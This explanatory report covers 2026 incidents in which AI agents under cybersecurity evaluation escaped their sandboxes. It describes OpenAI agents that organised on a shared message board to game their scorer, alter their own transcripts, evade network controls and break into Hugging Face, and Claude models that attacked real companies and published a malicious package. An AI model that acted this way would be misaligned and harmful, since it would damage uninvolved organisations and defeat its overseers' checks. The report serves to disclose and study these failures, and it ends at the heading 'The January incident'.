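# What AI developers' incident reports show about models exploiting their evaluation environments

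## What are evaluation sandboxes, and what counts as exploiting one?

An evaluation sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which developers test an AI model and which the model must not leave. Sandboxes matter most in cybersecurity tests, where the model's task is to attack software and an attack on the wrong machine could do damage. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, all acknowledged cases in which a model went beyond the limits of a test. In several cases, the model got into the live systems of organisations uninvolved in the test. Most of the disclosures followed a July incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

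### The parts of a cyber evaluation

Developers usually test an agent, which is an AI model run in a loop with tools so that it can act as well as answer. A language model on its own only produces text. Software called the harness gives the model its instructions, carries out the actions that its output calls for, such as running a program or opening a file, and feeds the results back so that the model can choose its next step. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and a transcript is the record of a run. Runs have grown longer since September 2024, when agents in the tests behind OpenAI's *o1 system card* had at most 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) reported an average of about 375 calls to the model per task for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

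Capture-the-flag tasks, a common form of test, come from hacking competitions between people. The testers set up a program or machine with a weakness and hide a short piece of text, the flag, where nobody can read it without breaking in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the model receives a fictional scenario, is told that the flag is on another machine on the network, and may choose how to reach it. Larger exercises, known as cyber ranges, imitate a whole network. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 concerns a cyber range in which, according to OpenAI (2026), the agent had to get through three connected environments to reach the final flag.

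When a run ends, a scorer, which may be a program or another model, determines whether it passed. The simplest scorer compares the text the agent submits with the real flag. This check is easy to run and its result is hard to dispute, but a match shows only that the agent obtained the flag, not how it did so.

### Why testers switch off the safeguards

A model in a released product runs with safeguards: classifiers that block dangerous requests, a system prompt from the developer, and monitors that watch the model's actions. Testers of cyber capability usually turn the classifiers off so that they measure the model rather than the classifiers. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 both ways. OpenAI's default filters stopped 88.2% of runs before the agent used any tools, and the remaining runs never got past reconnaissance. With the filters off, the model produced 120 working exploits. In its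 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published on 26 August 2026, OpenAI explained that developers need the result without filters because they have to know what the underlying model can do in order to design safeguards to match.

A model keeps what it learned in training when the filters are removed. Wang and colleagues still counted 36 refusals by GPT-5.4 and 23 by GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, and Anthropic pointed out that the Claude models in its own incidents had kept their safety training. But removing the filters takes away the outside check on the model's actions, so containment depends mostly on the sandbox. Anthropic acknowledged that testing without the safeguards is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

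### Why a sandbox is seldom sealed

An agent in a completely sealed sandbox would be short of tools, because programming depends on packages, ready-made components that programmers normally download from public registries on the internet. OpenAI therefore gave its research sandboxes an internal package server, running a commercial product called Artifactory, to use instead of the public registries. This reduced direct outside access and made the runs more reliable. Wang and colleagues used a proxy, a server that filters network traffic, to allow package downloads and some build tools and block everything else, partly for security and partly to stop agents from looking up answers on the web. In the exercise behind its incident report, AISI left the internet open so that agents could fetch their own tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker.

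Any such opening becomes part of the sandbox's boundary. If an agent can reach a package store from inside the sandbox, and the store can reach the internet, a flaw in the store is a possible way out. OpenAI's agents found one in July. A shared store also connects agents to one another. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, investigated the July events with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that Artifactory does not separate its users' activity, so agents meant to work in isolation could notice each other's package downloads.

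### ExploitGym

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues had published in May. The academics among them designed it, and co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design, arranged access to their companies' models and helped run some of the experiments.

ExploitGym measures the ability to exploit vulnerabilities, a narrower skill than finding them. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program, and at first an outsider can often use it only to crash the program. An exploit turns the mistake into something useful to an attacker. In ExploitGym, the agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the vulnerability and an input that triggers it. It has to develop these into an exploit that runs code with privileges an attacker should not have. By default, it does not receive the patch, which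 would reveal the cause of the vulnerability. Only code with those privileges can read the flag.

All 898 tasks come from real vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers had already fixed. Of these, 520 involve ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects; 185 involve V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers; and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. Testers can turn each target's standard defences on or off to measure their effect.

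In the published design, a correct flag is not enough to pass. Another agent reads the transcript and judges whether the exploit used the assigned vulnerability or an easier one. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 transcripts. One judge agreed with the experts on all 58, and the other on 56.

The judge makes a large difference to the results. With a two-hour limit and the targets' defences off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them through the assigned vulnerability. GPT-5.5 captured 210, with 120 through the assigned vulnerability. Wang and colleagues inspected some of the runs in which the agent used a different flaw. In most of them, the agent had come across a more promising flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. Less often, it concluded that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for new ones. When the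 researchers repeated the successful tasks with standard defences on, the total across seven models fell from 369 successes to 69. These scores are from May 2026 and cover the models of that month. Testers have continued to use the benchmark, and Anthropic has since reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on it.

The authors did not have a working solution for every task, and they warned that some of the vulnerabilities might be impossible to exploit, which became important in July. OpenAI also seems to have run the tasks without the judge. METR understood from its investigation that agents could have passed with a correct flag obtained by cheating.

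### Solving the task, gaming it and getting out

An agent that breaks into the target is doing what the testers asked, even if its method surprises them. OpenAI said in 2024 that most of its models' solutions to contest challenges were shortcuts the organisers had not foreseen. In one case, a simple technique worked where the challenge called for an advanced one. OpenAI counted these shortcuts as solutions.

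Reward hacking means earning a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In a sandbox, an agent might search for a stored copy of the answer, tamper with the scorer, or attack the machine hosting the test instead of the intended target. AISI prefers the term "cheating" for shortcuts that fall outside a task's scope or break an explicit rule, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested attempted to cheat in some runs of its cyber tests. The measured rates are lower bounds because the automated monitor can miss cases.

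Whether an agent has solved a task or hacked its reward depends on the rules the designers wrote. ExploitGym agents that captured a flag through a flaw other than the one assigned failed under the benchmark's rules, but they would have passed if the scorer had checked only for the flag. Wang and colleagues still regard those captures as an important sign of capability.

An agent may also leave the sandbox altogether. It leaves by an "open path" if a configuration mistake has left a route to the outside. This happened in tests at Irregular, a company that runs cyber evaluations for several developers. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but the machines did have it. OpenAI reported the same kind of mistake at Irregular and noted that the episode involved no sophisticated escape and no zero-day (a software flaw unknown to the software's maker). Leaving this way takes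 no special skill, and the agent may mistake whatever it finds outside for part of the exercise. "Open path" describes only how the agent gets out. In both companies' cases, the models then broke into real systems through basic weaknesses.

Leaving a sandbox by exploiting a flaw is different because the agent creates the route itself, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they used a zero-day in the package store. The agent has to be capable enough to defeat the barrier, and its exit is harder to attribute to confusion about where the exercise ended. Anthropic relied on this difference when it compared its incidents with OpenAI's. The technical difference is real, although Anthropic had an interest in emphasizing it because the comparison made its own models' behavior look milder.

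The categories can overlap within one run. For example, an agent may look for a leaked answer, which is reward hacking, and exploit a flaw in the sandbox to get it. The categories also don't cover every case. In AISI's late July incident, the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, so AISI was right to say that no model had escaped. But the agents acted against real people and organisations, which was outside the scope of the task. AISI had set limits on what the agents were allowed to do, but had not enforced them by restricting what the agents could reach.

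### Two earlier cases

The case usually associated with OpenAI's o1 dates from 2024 and involved o1-preview, an early release in the o1 series. The model tested was a research variant without the public version's additional safety training. OpenAI rated the cyber risk from o1-preview as low. In one attempt at a capture-the-flag task, a bug in the test infrastructure prevented the target from starting. Unable to connect to the target, the agent searched the network and found a management interface that a configuration mistake had left exposed on the host, the machine running the test. Through that interface it found the broken target and briefly tried to repair it. When this failed, it started its own copy of the target, from which it could read the flag.

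OpenAI classed this as reward hacking and reported that the infrastructure as a whole had stayed secure. It had not relied for security on the barrier between the agent's compartment and the host's controls, although crossing that barrier looks like a breakout. It called the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expected of its models. It also saw elements of power seeking, because the agent had achieved an otherwise impossible goal by acquiring resources the task did not provide. In the card for the finished o1, published that December, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had not observed this reward hacking with the new model.

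In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview described a test in which a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to try to escape a secured sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The sandbox was supposed to allow access to only a handful of approved services. The model developed a multi-step exploit that gave it broad internet access, and it emailed the researcher, who was not expecting the message. Without being asked, it also posted details of the exploit on several websites that were hard to find but public, apparently to demonstrate that it had succeeded.

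In this test, the model's task was to escape the sandbox by exploiting a flaw, so the escape is evidence of what it could do. Only the publication went beyond its instructions. Anthropic reported that the sandbox was separate from the system that held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that the agent did not demonstrate any ability to reach those weights or Anthropic's internal services.

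### Public reports in 2026

The reports of real events differ in how directly they identify the model. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and five days later OpenAI (2026) said it was one of its own. Meta did not name its model. The name in the table comes from the news site The Information, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026), and the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates the disclosure to 5 August. Google had known of its cases since July but acknowledged them only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked, as Willison (2026), a software developer, noted on 18 September. The October entry comes from Willison's running list of such incidents and concerns agents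 that submitted incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website. The table leaves out AISI's 28 September study of GPT-6 Astra because it took place in simulations.

| Date in 2026 | Publisher | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview (earlier version) |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Unknown at the time |
| 21 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and a pre-release model |
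| 30 July | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model |
| By 4 August | AISI | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 4 August | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol (AISI test); unnamed OpenAI models (Irregular test) |
| 5 August | Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Internal-only research model and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | Internal-only research model and GPT-5.6 Sol |
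| By 18 September | Google | Gemini |
| 9 October | Anthropic | Anthropic agents |

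## What did OpenAI's agents do in the Hugging Face incident?

Between 8 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym got out of their sandboxes, found one another on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. No person directed them. The fullest accounts come from OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR, which worked from different records. OpenAI had its own logs and the agents' transcripts. METR and Redwood Research analysed about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, nearly all from 7 July onwards. Hugging Face had its platform's logs and, while fighting the intrusion, recovered more from an outside machine the agents were using as a base. It published its findings on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The security writer Schneier reprinted the summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).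 The accounts agree on the order of events but differ on some details. All times below are in UTC.

### Misuse of the package store during training

Agents had been misusing Artifactory, the package store, for more than two months before they reached Hugging Face. They could write files to it as well as download from it, and many shared a single login. The earliest file OpenAI has found dates from 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. It tried to make Artifactory fetch outside material on its behalf, an attack called server-side request forgery. The attempt failed but left a file in the store.

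Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Its chain of thought, quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), shows that it did not expect a reply. On 13 May, other agents exploring the store found such notes and began adding their own. They could do this without exploiting a flaw because the shared login already allowed them to write files.

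By 26 May, agents had made Artifactory send requests to the internet, partly by using information from the message board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated OpenAI workload found six Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the web. They used these credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a small relay for web traffic there. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion.

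OpenAI was training several new research models during these weeks. One became the internal-only research model that drove the July attack, so that model had trained while an unofficial message board and a route to the internet were available.

### Administrator access and the outage

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in how it renewed login tokens. The flaw let them turn the ordinary shared login into an administrator's. An agent running the internal-only research model then created a lasting account for itself. Over the following days, agents installed add-ons that let them run their own commands inside Artifactory, and passed commands, results and credentials to one another on the message board. Staff discovered this activity through a monitoring alert on 27 June but allowed the test to continue.

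The volume of activity brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, OpenAI's responders found the unauthorised account and the add-ons, and realised that someone or something had taken over the store. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The replacement came online on 6 July. It no longer gave new research workloads the shared login, and it blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's maker.

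Rebuilding the store erased the message board. OpenAI says this was a side effect, because the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. METR saw only one transcript from before the rebuild, in which an agent gains administrator access and finds a board where agents with different tasks are helping one another. The transcript supports OpenAI's account of 26 June, but METR did not independently check the rest of the period before the rebuild.

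### From the restart to the open internet

OpenAI let its cyber tests resume on 7 July. According to METR, researchers then launched ExploitGym experiments with at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. The earliest transcripts in METR's collection begin at about 21:00 that evening. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent used Artifactory to open a public bug-tracking page. On 6 July, the rebuilt store had rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, but the repairs had not closed every route.

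Some agents also broke out of their own sandboxes (simulated computers that contain the test). On 9 July, two agents running the internal-only research model independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but it got around them by exploiting Artifactory, which was the weak point throughout the incident. Willison noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) that JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI with finding eight separate vulnerabilities.

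In Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, Alex Forman and colleagues investigated the attack from public traces. They found that this access at first let the agents load web pages but apparently not send data to them. The agents worked around this by combining ordinary public web services.

On 9 July, an agent exploited an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The application was for CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym, and it did not require a login. The agent gained full control of the customer's container, the isolated compartment in which the application ran. According to OpenAI, the agent was looking for a solution to its task that an earlier test might have left there, and it found nothing useful. But the container gave the agents a better base because it could run programs and reach the internet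 freely, and they later launched their attack on Hugging Face from it.

### The message board

The main board began with one stuck agent, which METR calls PHASEONE10841, a name the agent adopted from its task. The agent had noticed that it could create folders in part of Artifactory's cache, where the store keeps copies of downloaded packages. Seven hours later, it had concluded that its assigned vulnerability could not yield the flag. At about 23:00 on 8 July, it created a folder whose name was a request for help.

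OpenAI dates the board's first entry to 16:01 that day. This is compatible with METR's time if OpenAI counted the agent's first test folder and METR counted its first message. Other agents had set up a smaller board elsewhere in the store about five hours before that message.

After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the new board, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. One agent wrote in its chain of thought when it found the board, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. METR directly identified roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files and estimated that a few thousand more remained unclassified. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory in the period.

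Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested that flags could be calculated from information that ExploitGym's designers had published. Another agent later confirmed this by comparing a calculated flag with a real one. This gave the agents a way to produce correct answers without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that OpenAI was using the judge it describes to screen out cheats. Most of their later work on the board went into making a cheat look like a genuine solution.

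About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget for working on it. PHASEONE10841 sent its notes to the new agent, which became the main organiser of three lines of work: replacing the target programs with easier ones, interfering with the scorer and altering the agents' own transcripts. METR estimates that the new agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to this agent, often through others that had passed on part of an assignment.

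The agents coordinated with one another, using words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with shared equipment. Agents with identical tasks formed groups. Some agents persuaded others with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own attempts. In one set of experiments, volunteers tried to crash their own target programs to see whether Artifactory would load an easier version instead. If it didn't, the volunteer couldn't get its original target back.

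METR concluded that the group of agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. It was less sure how much coordination helped overall, because some of it may have distracted the agents from their goals. The agents also got in one another's way. OpenAI quoted a message in which one agent complained that another's programs were blocking its queue and that requests to pause had gone unanswered.

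Some agents refused to take part. One read about the attack on Hugging Face and called it "clearly unethical" in its chain of thought, adding, "We won't." OpenAI also found that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents got into Hugging Face's systems in three ways. They used credentials already exposed on the internet to act as ordinary users. They then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software to read files and run programs on its machines. They also found credentials on those machines, which they used to get into most of the other systems they reached.

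The agent PHASEONE10841 started the search for credentials. According to METR, on the morning of 9 July it found a Hugging Face dataset containing records of another AI model's attempts at CyberGym. The dataset's owner approved each reader by hand, so the agent asked on the board whether anyone had a Hugging Face login. At 09:41 the next day, an agent found working user credentials in a public Hugging Face dataset and posted them to the board. OpenAI counted 14 credentials, all with permission to upload material, while METR described two.

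For the rest of 10 July, the agents mostly requested access to private datasets, and a few received it. They also tried to open their own accounts, but OpenAI told METR that it had not seen any attempt succeed. The exposed credentials were therefore important because they let the agents upload datasets, even though they carried only users' privileges.

Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets on machines called workers, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in that process. At 04:38 on 11 July, a specially made dataset caused a worker to return private files from its own storage, including credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems. The credentials were on the message board within half an hour. This file-disclosure flaw did not let the agents run commands, but shortly after 16:00 another agent ran commands through an injection flaw, which makes software treat supplied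 data as instructions.

Hundreds of agents dropped their other work to join in, and a few assigned jobs to the rest. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that more than 90% soon took part, although some may have done so only briefly. By the afternoon, around 700 agents were involved, and about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack.

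That evening, an agent built a tool for controlling many workers at once. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers. They also gained full control of at least one of the underlying machines and administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of machines that Hugging Face manages as one system. In a second cluster, they created a container with high privileges. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on one worker to controlling parts of several clusters in less than 13 hours.

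At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but it suspects an outside process ended their runs, because the agents had not discussed a shared deadline.

The remaining agents did much of the most intrusive work. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. One agent used signing keys taken from Hugging Face to forge a login token, then used the token to download a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account. According to *Swarm traces*, agents also searched the company's internal Slack messages for information about their test.

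Late on 12 July, the agents used a stolen credential to connect their base on Modal to Hugging Face's private network. This let them bypass the network restrictions around Hugging Face's source code and download four private repositories. On 13 July, an agent altered one private repository and submitted the change as a draft for review, which caused an automated system to run the agent's code. Hugging Face never adopted the change or released any software containing it.

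Hugging Face locked the agents out that day. The last action it recovered was at 14:14. Some agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working, and one decided to wait because it attributed the error to an overloaded service. Hugging Face's interactive reconstruction, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, shows activity spiking on the third day, 11 July. METR found that traffic on the message board peaked on the same day.

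The published counts measure different parts of the incident:

| Measure | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that used the main message board | About 1,200 | METR |
| Messages and files on the board | More than 70,000 | METR |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 | METR |
| Attacker actions recovered from logs | About 17,600 | Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face workers on which agents ran code | 41 | OpenAI |
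| Private code repositories downloaded | 4 | OpenAI |

The break-in did not help the agents on their tests. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, whereas Hugging Face had inferred that they wanted to steal solutions. OpenAI was not using the judge, so an agent would have passed if it had just submitted the calculated flag on 9 July.

### Which model did what

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran the internal-only research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, though it could not rule out a small contribution from other models. Sol's share of the message board seems to have been larger than its share of the attack. OpenAI searched its ExploitGym records for traces of the board and gave METR the 1,196 matching transcripts, of which 122, or about 10%, came from Sol.

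The two models are similar in size. OpenAI had trained the internal-only research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few of its staff used it. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI called it a "pre-release model", which suggested that a public launch was coming. A week later, OpenAI clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built the model to follow every request or to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

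Agents running this model carried out the main series of actions against Hugging Face, from the exposure of private files on 11 July to the theft of source code. They also broke into the CyberGym application on Modal and developed most of the methods for getting around OpenAI's network restrictions.

GPT-5.6 Sol mostly repeated or extended what other agents had already done. In OpenAI's account, one Sol agent confirmed that exposed Hugging Face credentials worked and used them to create a repository. Another reproduced the injection attack on a different worker and obtained temporary credentials, but Hugging Face's permissions stopped it from reading more widely. Two others used stolen credentials to read rows from private datasets, and one of them copied the rows into a public dataset.

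Sol's smaller role still matters because customers were already using the model, although with the safeguards the test left out. The figures do not show which model was more likely to misbehave, because OpenAI withheld some details of how many agents it launched and how long they could run.

### Activity inside OpenAI's own network

The agents also attacked OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI treats this as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in, although both involved some of the same agents and tools.

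Starting on 9 July, agents tried to replace a test target with one they controlled. They exploited another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to store their own software under the name of a trusted CyberGym target. If OpenAI's systems had started or restarted that target, they could have loaded the agents' version, which would have made the task easy. The agents did replace the stored target, but OpenAI found no evidence that any test loaded their version.

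On 13 July, agents took over Artifactory again while Hugging Face was shutting them out of its systems. They used a flaw that let them run code inside Artifactory, stole its key for signing login tokens and forged an administrator's credential. The repairs made in early July had closed the previous route to administrator access but not this one.

The activity peaked on 19 July, when agents adapted a published exploit for a known Linux kernel flaw, broke out of the container that housed Artifactory and gained control of the machine it ran on. From there they moved to other systems. In a separate test that day, agents found signing keys and forgery tools that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store, and used them to become administrators again. These agents ran on a third model, also internal-only, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra but with different later training.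 They could continue the earlier agents' work without any contact with them.

The agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the cloud storage where OpenAI kept them. They also created public connections that may have exposed a small part of the research infrastructure to the internet. Some agents took control of the machines that ran their test. At 17:34, an agent captured a CyberGym flag with a working exploit of the kind the test was meant to measure. Three minutes later, OpenAI's staff began shutting down the ExploitGym runs.

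Responders then removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages. They did not learn that they were dealing with the Hugging Face intruder until 20 July, when they contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials they had found and heard that the company had already replaced two of them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were one.

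### Effects on other organisations

In its update of 28 July, OpenAI reported that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face incident. They used one account as a relay and another to store data. They only read material in the other two, and neither of those helped them break into Hugging Face. OpenAI also reported finding a few accounts that agents had entered during other tests.

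The storage account belonged to a user of a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Agents had found the login in a public archive of pasted text, and used the account from 9 to 13 July to store programs, credentials and stolen data. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of this account. The damage at Modal was also limited to a customer's container. Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way".

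The agents left some of their material publicly accessible. Forman and colleagues found almost a million short links in which agents had stored fragments of programs and data, and they reassembled more than 80,000 files from these fragments. Some files contained Hugging Face credentials and other sensitive information. Swarm traces reports that the links remained online for more than two months after the attack. Hugging Face confirmed that it had revoked the credentials in July and that the material duplicated items it already knew about, but it had not known of these links.

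The investigators came across the links through an earlier episode. Three of them work at Parse, a startup, and had learned in September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. An investigation published on Collusion.wiki had already found that OpenAI's agents were using several outside websites to share answers to web-research tasks. These cases were much less serious than the Hugging Face intrusion, but they show that OpenAI's agents had already used other organisations' services to get around the limits of their tasks before July.

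### What the agents did not reach or change

Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models, datasets or applications on its platform. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July also confirmed that the company's published software packages and container images were clean. This mattered because a hidden change to a popular model or package could have spread to the people who downloaded it.

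On 16 July, the company was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. According to the later summary reprinted by Schneier, the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only other customer records they read were technical data about searches on the dataset server. Agents also copied some private material into public repositories, in at least one case in encrypted form, so the owners of the five datasets may have had data copied as well as read.

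OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or the operation or availability of its products. The agents took over an Artifactory installation that OpenAI ran for its own research, separate from the cloud service that JFrog sells to other companies.

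## How did Claude models reach real organisations from a test?

Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that Anthropic believed were sealed off from the internet. After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of its own cyber tests for cases in which a model had got online. It reviewed 141,006 runs and on 30 July disclosed three incidents across six runs, affecting three organisations. Irregular had built the test environments used in all three incidents. By then Anthropic had made contact with two of the organisations, and neither had noticed an intrusion.

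In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a case from January, also in an environment built by Irregular, which brought the total to four incidents and seven runs. The July search had missed this case because it overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found nothing else as serious.

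These incidents were simpler than the one at Hugging Face. In each run, a single agent worked for 10 to 34 hours. It didn't coordinate with other agents or try to hide what it had done.

### A false statement in the prompt

All four tests were capture-the-flag tasks. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that its environment was a simulation and that it had no internet access. But the machines had a live connection, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Neither company knew about the connection until the July review.

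The prompt also did not limit where the model could look for the flag or list which systems belonged to the exercise. The sentence about the internet described the environment but did not forbid anything, so an agent that found a working connection could use it without disobeying an instruction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, recommends that testers write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment.

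In three of the four incidents, the agent turned to outside systems after getting stuck on its assigned target. In two of those three, the target had become unreachable, so the agent could no longer complete the task as intended. In the fourth, Mythos 5 instead decided early in its run to use a method that relied on the internet.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name

In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target without success. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company, found the live website of a real company with a nearly identical name, and attacked that company instead. The same thing happened in three other runs of the test.

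In July, Anthropic reported that the agents in the four runs had extracted credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. It called this the most serious impact it had found. The September account adds that, in the run Anthropic studied most closely, the agent downloaded the email addresses of all the company's users, collected chat histories and deleted a user's account. The agent stopped when the company's server no longer responded.

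In all four runs, the agent eventually acknowledged in its chain of thought that the company was real. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because the website was reachable from the test network and had the right name.

To learn more about what the model believed, Anthropic restarted it from various points in the transcript and asked it questions. The model said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. When the researchers then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission.

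### Claude Mythos 5 and the software package

Claude Mythos 5 also had to break into a fictional company. It found a document indicating that someone at the company would install a certain software package, which did not yet exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. It decided to publish a harmful package under that name and wait for the company to install it. Anthropic considers it plausible that the test's designers intended this solution, which would have harmed nobody in a sealed sandbox.

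The agent was using the real PyPI, however, and spent most of the run trying to register an account there. At one point it tried to use credentials for online payment services and searched for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number for the registration. Those attempts failed, but it eventually registered another way and published three versions of the package.

Fifteen real systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, less than an hour after publication. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to get into that company's live database. When the agent published the package, it did not know the company existed. It was preparing another harmful package when the run timed out.

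Early in the run, the agent had noted in its chain of thought that the protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". It then reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". But it decided that the internet it was using was simulated. According to Anthropic, one reason was that it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, although they were genuine. It also took the systems' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged.

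The agent never seriously reconsidered this conclusion. When the security scanners began installing its package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

Anthropic later measured how the model's stated belief changed by restarting it from many points in the run and asking whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The model became more certain that nothing was real even as the evidence against that view grew. Later in the run, the share jumped back to about 40% after the system condensed the model's earlier history to save space, which suggests that the accumulated record of its own reasoning had influenced its answers.

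### The internal research model that stopped

The third model disclosed in July was an unnamed internal research model that Anthropic considers roughly as capable as Mythos 5. It was working on its task as intended when the test environment automatically shut down the target at its 24-hour limit. While looking for the target, the model reached the public internet.

Unlike Mythos 5, this agent tested whether the internet was real, spending about 50,000 tokens (units of text) on the question. The evidence was mixed. For example, the security certificates were genuine, but some replies seemed to arrive too quickly to have crossed a real network. The agent concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet.

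The agent then searched for the flag elsewhere, scanning roughly 9,000 targets. It assumed that the machines near its original target belonged to other contestants, but they belonged to unrelated organisations. It attacked several and got into one company's system through basic weaknesses, including exposed credentials. It downloaded files and installed a script that let it control the system remotely. Anthropic first reported in September that the agent had entered several of these systems, but corrected this the next day.

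Near the end of the run, the agent recognised the name of a real company and realised that the system it had entered had no connection to the exercise. It declared the company out of scope and stopped the attack without anyone telling it to.

In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. But when its researchers replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. The original outcome may therefore have been lucky, although the model might have backed away later in other replays.

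The researchers also gave the model a way to end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. In every replay with this option, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target. The original attack might never have happened if the model had had this option.

### The January incident

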